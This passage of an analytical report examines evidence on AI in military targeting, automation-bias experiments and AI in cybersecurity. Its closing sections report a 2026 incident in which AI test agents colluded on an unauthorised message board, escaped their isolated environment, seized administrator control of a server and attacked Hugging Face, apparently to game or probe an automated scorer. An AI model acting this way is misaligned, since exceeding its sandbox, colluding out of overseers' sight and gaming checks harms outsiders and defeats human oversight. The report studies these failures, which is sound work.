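The counts are uncertain, because AFRICOM does not claim every strike that others attribute to it. *Appendix A* (2023), compiled from Airwars data, lists 329 likely US strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. A United Nations analysis, described in a press report archived by News Sniffer, covers almost the same months as Shabibi's "before" period. It lists 74 airstrikes by all parties and classes only 14 as US-supported, while Shabibi counts 64 US strikes in his period. The UN analysis also attributes 42 of the 57 civilian casualties to Kenyan forces. Airwars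 also seems to use more than one counting method. Its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from declared or likely US actions, fewer than the 104 that Shabibi finds in four years. He may have included strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement.

Record-keeping also changed. Much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If monitors looked harder in 2019 than in 2016, recorded deaths would have risen even without a rise in actual deaths. The military's own figures are no substitute. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that AFRICOM tracked seven reports of attacks by American and allied forces in the first half of 2019. The attacks had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but AFRICOM acknowledged no civilian casualties for the whole year. The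 Intercept (2019) reported that AFRICOM had also disavowed all of Amnesty's findings about earlier strikes.

The biggest gap is that the number of strikes that used Maven is classified. If it was 30 of the 153, and the other 123 were as deadly as strikes had been before, those 123 would account for 48 deaths. That would leave 31 deaths for the 30 Maven strikes, or about one each, more than two and a half times the old rate. If Maven supported all 153, the death rate for Maven strikes was only a third higher than the old rate. If the looser rules caused the whole increase, Maven may have added no deaths, or even prevented some.

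The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, fairly claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But the comparison is so coarse that it would probably have missed a moderate improvement. It gives no good reason to believe that Maven made each strike more dangerous or that Maven is critical to protecting civilians, as Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept.

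### Lavender and the Gospel

Two targeting systems that Israel's armed forces used in Gaza have caused even more argument. The Gospel proposes buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender picks out people by their apparent links to Hamas. The first detailed account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which had interviewed six intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender had at one point marked 37,000 people, and a manual check of a sample had found that about 10% of the names were wrong. One source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. Airwars quotes him as saying he had "zero added-value as a human". At 20 seconds per name, one officer would need about five working weeks to check all 37,000.

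If the sample was representative, 10% of the 37,000 people marked, or 3,700, were marked wrongly, though not necessarily attacked. The true number could be higher, because officers who check a name against the same intercepts and phone records that Lavender used may repeat its mistakes. The number also depends on what the officers counted as an error, since they might disagree about whether a man who once drove a Hamas official was correctly marked.

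The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about wording, since software that cross-references intelligence can also rank suspects. The statement that analysts examined targets independently conflicts with the account of the officer who described 20-second reviews. Both could be accurate, because he might have been describing one unit in one period, while the military was describing what its directives required.

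The Washington Post published a different account in December 2024. Kahn and colleagues rely on it in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, where they conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The footnote is a brief reading of one newspaper article, on a controversy they say is outside the scope of their paper, so it should not by itself outweigh the officers' testimony.

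A reported error rate for AI targeting software means little without the threshold that produced it. Such software typically gives each person a score, and a commander decides how high the score must be for a name to go on the list. Suppose that a strict threshold produces a list of 1,000 names, of which 50 are wrong. If the commander lowers the threshold and the list grows to 4,000 names, of which 800 are wrong, the error rate rises from 5% to 20% without any change to the software.

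The lower threshold also leaves less time for each review. If the same officers must check four times as many names in the same hours, each name gets a quarter of the time. Commanders could therefore have caused the short reviews by choosing a low threshold, so the two accounts could both be true. Logs of how long each file stayed open and what threshold was in force that week would show whether this happened.

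Separately from identifying targets, commanders decide how many bystanders they will accept killing to reach one. Rules of engagement can cover both this limit and the confidence levels for identification, though Kahn and colleagues equate Israel's rules with the confidence levels. Even if Lavender had never marked the wrong man, strikes on men at home with their families could have killed many civilians. The total death toll in Gaza therefore cannot show how accurate Lavender was.

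### Why speed leaves better records

Targeting software can record the time of every step, so military staff can calculate their speed as they work. They learn that a target was wrong only if somebody later finds out what was there. That usually means inspecting the rubble in hostile territory or trusting people the attackers may consider biased. If a missile hits an empty building that planners took for a weapons store, there may be no complaint, and the error then goes unrecorded.

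Developers also improve what commanders judge them on. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its developers by how efficient targeting became, according to Probasco. This left them free to change the design, and is much better than judging them by paperwork. But it rewarded them for making the process faster, and Probasco mentions no comparable goal for reducing misidentifications.

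Governments then publish the numbers that make them look good. In April 2026 the White House announced that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, and gave totals for command centres, air defences and industrial sites. Klare notes that the White House called all of them legitimate military targets, which amounts to claiming an error rate of zero. According to IBTimes UK, AFRICOM still announces strikes in Somalia but stopped sharing casualty assessments with reporters in spring 2025.

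When the military does investigate, it requires a fair amount of proof. AFRICOM confirmed that it had carried out strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025, but said that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths did not meet its "preponderance of the evidence" standard. It did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. The standard is reasonable for assigning responsibility for a particular death, but it will tend to undercount total civilian deaths because cases with thin evidence add nothing to the count.

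Even when the military confirms that a strike killed a civilian, researchers may be unable to find out whether AI played a part. On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, said afterwards that computer vision had helped to identify threats. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later accepted that the strike had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a Centcom spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, and then that the military had "no way of knowing".

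Secrecy may be only part of the problem, because for some strikes nobody may have recorded whether AI was involved. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to select the target. Yet the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run Maven, puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. The record of AI use therefore seems to exist early in the targeting cycle but to be lost before the strike.

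### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing rates of harm with and without AI requires the total number of strikes in each group, and neither total is public for any war. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether software had found the target, moved it up a list or only displayed it. To compare similar strikes, they would also need to know the type of target, the weapon, the number of people living nearby, the age of the intelligence and the rules in force. Investigators would then have to examine both groups equally thoroughly, ideally without knowing which strikes had used AI.

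Researchers would also need data on many strikes. If civilian harm occurs in 14% of strikes without AI, a study would need about 600 strikes with AI and 600 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Shabibi had 217 in total. The Iran war produced more than enough, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there, which leaves almost none for comparison. Earlier wars are more promising. If the Pentagon released the date each unit received Maven, researchers could compare units that already had it with units still waiting for it, in the same months and under the same rules.

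Researchers sometimes measure civilians killed per combatant instead. An investigation of 884 air operations, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, found 2.3 civilians killed for every combatant in the first months of Trump's second term, and linked the toll to the rules for authorising strikes. This ratio makes it easier to compare large attacks with small ones, but it depends on who is counted as a combatant. If a targeting system mistakes a civilian for a militant and the casualty record repeats the mistake, the error can lower the ratio.

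Armed forces could measure misidentification before anyone is killed. Each week, staff could draw a random sample of approved targets, some proposed by software and some by analysts, and have a separate team check them before the strike. The team would count every wrong identification, including those that would have harmed nobody. The reported check of Lavender's names was a version of this, so it seems possible even during an intense war. The team would need sources that the original analysts had not used, to avoid a common-cause failure.

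## Experiments on how people use advice from AI

Wartime records rarely show what an officer would have decided without the software. Experimenters can find out by giving advice to some people and not others, or by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. They also know the correct answer, so they can count every mistake. But their experiments leave out most of what surrounds a real decision, including colleagues, orders and consequences.

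### Early experiments with flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer. The researchers told both groups that their instruments were 100% reliable, so students with the computer could check its advice against them. The computer was very reliable but imperfect, and students who had it still performed worse than those who had only the instruments.

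Skitka's report *Automation*, which seems to describe the same experiment, shows that the computer helped on average. Accuracy across all events was 88.67% with it and 83.68% without it. The computer did harm on the six "error" events, when it failed. Students without it responded correctly to 97% of those. The computer was right 88% of the time, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88%, almost the same as the group that had it. This doesn't prove that the group copied it, since they could have caught some of its mistakes and made some of their own.

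Psychologists call the two forms of automation bias errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the software does not flag). In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. They also found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. One possible reason is that trained people can question wrong advice but have nothing to question when the software fails to flag a problem.

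Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots of computerised aircraft that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it may mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Some pilots also reported remembering cues that they had expected but that never appeared, much as sailors on the Vincennes reported that an aircraft was descending when the ship's recordings show it was not.

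### When good software makes people careless

In a 2016 review of this research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues, who quote the review, call this a paradox.

This is less of a paradox if one counts all the mistakes. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and its trusting users follow 80% of the wrong ones. They make 8 mistakes. Suppose a worse program gets 200 wrong, and its warier users follow 30% of those. They make 60. The better program produces more automation bias but far fewer mistakes. The danger is that users may keep their habits when conditions change. If the good program starts getting 200 wrong in an unfamiliar theatre and its users still follow 80% of those, they will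 make 160 mistakes.

In the medical experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made far fewer prescribing errors when software correctly warned them. But they also missed errors that the software did not flag, and acted on warnings that were wrong. Complex tasks and interruptions had no effect on these mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to make the problem worse. The researchers add that the remedies tested so far, including those meant to make people verify the advice, have had little success.

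### Nine countries and an aircraft to identify

Most early studies were small and used American participants. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of adults in each country, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

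Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn recorded how often they did.

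The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners overestimate their own understanding (the Dunning-Kruger effect). They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, and experts to know its limits. The results seem to fit this prediction. On an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, people with the lowest score had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. That chance peaked at 25% for people with higher scores, then fell to 16% at the highest score.

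The study is better evidence that reliance rises with a little knowledge than that it falls with a lot. The coefficients that Horowitz and Kahn report give 16% only at an index score of 1.0, and nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At the highest scores anyone achieved, they give about 19%, nearly the same as at the lowest scores. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

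Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it includes people who corrected a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so the typical participant had good reason to listen to an adviser. Other influences on switching after AI advice were small. Harder rounds raised it by 3.5 percentage points, describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7 points, and each extra correct practice answer lowered it by about one point.

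### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offering a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points for completing the survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

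The participants compared the aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, was described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and gave either right or wrong advice. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answers.

The totals suggest that the survey used the nine conditions about equally often. If so, the advice was right only half the time, and the description of the adviser did not help participants tell when it was right. A participant who ignored all the advice would have done no worse on average, though no participant could have known this.

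The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. (The article also gives lower rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, without explaining the difference.) The cadets paid more attention to how the adviser's testing was described. On the lower measure, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was "extensively" tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public's rates were almost the same for both. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of justified confidence. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, but this means an exaggerated claim about testing could mislead them more than it would the public.

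### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to work out the correct answer. They counted a round as automation bias if the participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. The public did this in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%).

These totals include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. If half the rounds had wrong advice, counting only those rounds doubles the rates to about 18% and 8%. The researchers also report rates of 18.2% and 8.3%, from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. These rates are therefore higher than the totals because they exclude the rounds with correct advice, and the adjustments make little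 difference.

Even the second pair understates how often people gave in when the AI contradicted them, because participants whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and had no reason to switch. The public got 52% right in practice, and the cadets 77%. The last row of the table assumes that each group was as accurate in the easier rounds.

| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of | Public | Cadets |
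|---|---|---|
| **All easier rounds with AI advice** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Rounds with wrong advice (adjusted)** | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| **Rounds where wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate)** | about 35% | about 10% |

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and cadets did so in 44.4%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their algorithm aversion.

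But the researchers count advice as followed only when a participant switches to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received advice that agreed with her and kept her answer therefore seems to count as having rejected the advice. The researchers write that they looked for advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 rounds, close to the 516 reported. Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants are, so there should have been only about 260 contradictions.

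We can roughly estimate how many of these "rejections" were real. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds and were counted as rejecting it in 229. If they were right 77% of the time on their own, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 258 rounds. That leaves about 30 real rejections, or 6% of all 516 rounds. The same calculation for the public gives about 304, or 19% of 1,592 rounds.

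These estimates are uncertain because the practice rounds had no time limit, so participants may have done worse later. But they suggest that the cadets could be much less averse to good advice than the public, despite the nearly identical rates of 45.1% and 44.4%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They already have the data to resolve this, by reporting results separately for participants whose first answer was right and those whose first answer was wrong.

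### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. The cadets knew more about AI and were more worried about its dangers. But in the statistical model restricted to cases where the advice was wrong, neither AI background nor trust in AI significantly predicted who would follow it. Being at West Point did, but that could reflect many differences between the cadets and the comparison group.

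One possible explanation is skill at the task. The cadets could usually identify the aircraft themselves, while the public was close to guessing. Someone who can see that the wing tips are wrong can reject bad advice whatever their attitude to AI. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

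The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after language models had become familiar. They argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. This is reasonable for the task, but less so for attitudes towards an adviser described as an "AI algorithm". The cadets were volunteers, and the 293 who did not complete the survey may have been less interested or less careful. Surveying first-year and final-year cadets in the same month would better test whether their education made the difference.

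The design probably reduced automation bias in both groups. Everyone had to give an answer before seeing the advice, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, cites evidence that answering first makes people less likely to over-rely on AI. An officer who reviews a list of proposed targets usually sees the software's answer first. The 8.3% rate may therefore be an underestimate for such work, even for people as capable as the cadets.

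### Labels on a gunner's screen

In August and September 2024, Australian researchers tested a task closer to combat. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached a member of the patrol. Trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but the rules allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some strangers had a rifle or another gun, and others had a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong.

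The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that optimists and pessimists about military AI may both be wrong to assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. They suggest that their warning that labels could be wrong may have led trainees to ignore all the labels, and that people tend to trust their own eyes.

Correct labels did not measurably help the trainees, even though they made many mistakes that good labels could have corrected. The researchers seem to have used an ordinary logit model. If so, their coefficients imply that in the clearer footage of one set of clips, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, meaning they usually shot the man with the camera.

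With so few trainees, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In the clearer footage from the other set of clips, the margin of error is so wide that correct labels could have done anything from cutting the odds of a right decision by about a quarter to more than tripling them, relative to the average clip. The result fits the West Point finding that future officers do not automatically defer to AI. But ignoring a correct "camera" label is no safer than believing an incorrect "rifle" label.

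### What senior officers say they trust

Both experiments used trainees, but Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the colleges' students include future generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate several invented products whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. Officers rated their trust in nine versions of a military AI system used in a large war, which differed in nine features, such as purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and the number of civilians killed.

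Civilian deaths affected officers' trust most. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust fell to 0.47 for systems with the highest civilian toll. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also preferred systems that shared control with a person (0.68) to fully autonomous ones (0.59), and trusted full autonomy least when the system carried out strikes. They trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, but whether the regulation was American or international made no significant difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which would be algorithm aversion if he acted on it.

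Lushenko thinks these answers contradict the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. But the answers are weak evidence of how officers would act, though they are good evidence of what officers value. The survey listed how many civilians each system had killed, which an officer deciding whether to approve a target cannot know. A person who sincerely distrusts a system and gives it a low rating in a survey can also still approve its proposals at the end of a long shift, because checking them takes effort.

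### Advice from language models

In the aircraft task, the advice was a single word, "friendly" or "enemy". A language model can also give reasons, answer objections and summarise the evidence. Most of the experimental evidence on how professionals respond to this kind of advice comes from medicine.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 article, describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice.

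The clinicians' confidence is a particular problem for any procedure that asks an officer how sure he is before he approves a strike. If the software raises his confidence whether or not he is right, his answer won't help his commander decide which cases to recheck. Having the model explain its answers may not solve this. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, though they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a visible feature in a photograph could therefore help an analyst more than a persuasive paragraph about a building's military importance.

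Officers may be better or worse than doctors at catching bad advice from an AI. A doctor can usually examine the patient and order another test, while an intelligence analyst may have only a file. But military staffs can require a second source before they act, and facing an adversary gives them a reason for suspicion that doctors rarely have.

### From one person to a staff

Experiments on individuals hold the organisation constant. The researcher decides how much time people have, what they see first and whether they may refuse. In a military staff, commanders and integrators decide these things, and their choices can matter more than any individual's bias.

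Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. If officers review all of them and approve wrong ones at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, about 4 wrong targets get through. At the public's rate of 18.2%, about 9 do. If the commander wants the strikes sooner, and officers review only half the list and approve the rest unseen, about 27 get through even at the cadets' rate, 25 of them unreviewed. Halving the number of reviews therefore adds 23 errors, while replacing the cadets with untrained civilians adds only 5. The example also overstates how well review works, because it assumes that officers can find the error in the material they are given, as the cadets could. If a target file contains an old description of a building, nothing in the file may show that the description is out of date.

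An organisation can also tell people how much to rely on a machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight manual tells them to because the computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than they would, so their heavy reliance is correct. If a manual gave the same instruction for a targeting program that was not reliable enough to justify it, an officer who obeyed would behave exactly like one with automation bias, but retraining him would not fix the faulty instruction. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute such errors to senior leaders rather than operators, and suggest testing the idea with teams in a laboratory.

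Kahn thinks armed forces may be able to manage these risks better than companies, because testing, doctrine and training give them unusual control over their users. But they can also use that control to demand more approvals per hour. The cadets' results can't show how they would behave under a superior who wanted faster approvals, because nobody in the experiment outranked them or was waiting for their answer.

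Officials have reported overreliance on Maven at Central Command before the Minab strike. Some staff allegedly expected it to flag old intelligence and were reassured when no warning appeared, which would be an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors, because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice. In the flight-simulator studies, which could measure them, neither a second person nor training about automation bias reduced these errors. Those studies are the most relevant experimental evidence about the officials' claim, though they used cockpit tasks and much older automation.

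A more direct test would use whole staffs in an exercise. Researchers could plant outdated records among the target files and tell only some teams, chosen at random, that the software does not check the age of its intelligence. They could also vary how many files each team must review in an hour. Counting how many planted records each team approved would show whether the warning still helped at the faster pace.

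## Failures of AI and automation in cybersecurity

Network defenders make thousands of decisions a day and log most of them, so they should find it easier than a military staff to learn how often their software is wrong. But real attacks are so rare among the events they monitor that even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation's computers record 1,000,000 events a day, and 10 of them belong to real attacks. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the 10 malicious events and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its roughly 1,010 alarms are real.

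If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a day's alarms take 84 hours, or ten to eleven analysts on eight-hour shifts. Each analyst would find about one real attack a day among a hundred alarms, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time. Detecting every attack would barely change the share of real alarms, because it would add only one every ten days. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag about 10 harmless events a day instead of 1,000.

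According to *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks, face tens of thousands of alerts a day. Few are genuine attacks, and the analysts overlook threats and burn out. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. An analyst can reasonably ignore any single alert because it is almost certainly false, but missing one real attack may do more harm than all the time saved was worth.

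With so many false alarms, it is tempting to have AI screen them. Suppose a language model reads each day's 1,010 alarms, 10 of them real, and dismisses 95% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones. Analysts then see only about 60 alarms a day, including nine or so real ones, but the model dismisses a real attack every two days on average. A manager who checked 50 of its dismissals at random each day would find one of these mistakes about every five or six weeks.

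Human reviewers also miss some attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) estimates how many using a mathematical model, not field data. Without review, the modelled software detects 98.4% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. If analysts review every alarm, the rate of false alarms that lead to action falls to 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5%, because the paper assumes that analysts recognise only 90% of real attacks. Review is therefore more worthwhile when a mistaken response could do great harm, such as disconnecting a hospital's network, than when it would do little, such as locking someone's account for ten minutes.

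### Analysts who work with AI

In one of the most detailed recent field studies, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for about 14 months. The research team built an assistant, based on a language model, that gathers the evidence for an alert from several systems and drafts a report. The assistant can read those systems but not change them, so the only damage from a bad run is a wasted investigation. In the last four months of the study, experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts.

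The analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, though this figure relies on their own estimates of how long the work took by hand. Banstola and colleagues think the analysts accepted the assistant mainly because they could easily check its output. The assistant laid out evidence in the format they already used, and later versions included screenshots of each lookup's results.

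A high rate of reuse is not evidence of accuracy, because it counts analysts who pasted in a wrong report along with those who checked a correct one and agreed with it. When nearly every alert is harmless, a program that called every alert harmless would seldom give anyone a reason to object. In the same study, analysts who adapted the assistant's instructions became more comfortable trusting it. Their trust is justified if their changes made the assistant more accurate, but they may also trust it because they helped make it. Managers could test whether the trust is justified by planting simulated attacks in the queue and counting how many of them the analysts closed as harmless.

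Most of the analysts at this centre were students learning the job. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI assistance gave people a strong sense of understanding, although they learned the least. If that holds in security work, a centre that trains beginners on finished drafts may produce analysts who are worse at spotting bad drafts.

Elsewhere, analysts have used language models more like a reference book. Banstola and colleagues summarise a study by Singh and colleagues of 45 analysts who made 3,090 queries over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey that seems to cover the same study, reports that the analysts used GPT-4, most often to explain computer commands (31%) and then to write and edit text (22%). Only some of the analysts kept using it. The analysts still made the decisions themselves,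 which may have been wise given the errors found in a study by Kramer and colleagues of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, while summaries that analysts wrote with the model could save effort and read better.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that an AI assistant called CyberAlly reduced false positives from 70% to 35% in a simulated operations centre. The starting rate was lower than the 99% in the invented example. Analysts verified CyberAlly's decisions at first and supervised it less as they came to trust it, though they sometimes had to reverse a block it had imposed by mistake. Analysts who come to trust a program by watching it handle frequent attacks learn little about how it handles rare ones.

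None of these results shows how often analysts dismiss a real attack because the AI called it harmless, which is the most important figure. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how different confidence signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate, especially where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Experiments on automation bias suggest that a missing warning is harder to guard against than a wrong one, and most wrong dismissals in alert triage would involve a missing warning.

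### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Although no AI decision caused the crashes, nobody had the chance to overrule the update as an analyst can overrule a recommendation.

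The update was a data file describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. The file relied on 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, and the computer crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike had software that checked such files before release, but a bug in that software caused it to pass the file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the affected computers were crashing each time they started, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the Falcon program but not its data files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once, so a customer who had chosen the delay could still lose every machine. Backup computers were no help if they also ran Falcon. This made the incident a common-cause failure across thousands of otherwise unconnected organisations.

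CrowdStrike sent files to everyone at once because attackers may use a new technique within hours, and customers are exposed until they receive the update. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000, and waited an hour, the crashes would have been obvious, and the other 99% would have gone without the new protection for one hour. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases. They work well for faults that appear immediately, but an update that made Falcon miss one kind of attack could pass through every stage unnoticed.

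### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own tests had harmed outsiders. The tests involved agents, which are language models that can run commands and use software over many steps to complete a task. Developers ask agents to break into simulated computers to learn what malicious users could do with a model. They usually switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers get, because those would hide the model's full ability. This leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for outsiders.

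According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in a test called ExploitGym reached the internet in July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

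The test's design contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR explains that some tasks were accidentally impossible, because it is not always easy to tell whether a software weakness can be exploited. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked.

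The two investigations describe the attack's purpose differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI also says that most agents already had the correct answer but had concluded that the scorer would reject it because of how they got it, which partly supports METR's view. The scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

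### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed agents leaving each other messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity put an internal server out of service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The security team took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

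OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Other employees had seen it in May, and so had the responders in June. As reportedly happened before the Minab strike, the people making the decision lacked relevant information that others in the organisation had.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, but adds that this is clearer in hindsight. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they handled that month and how many were false alarms. Still, a mistaken halt would only have wasted some computing time and delayed the project.

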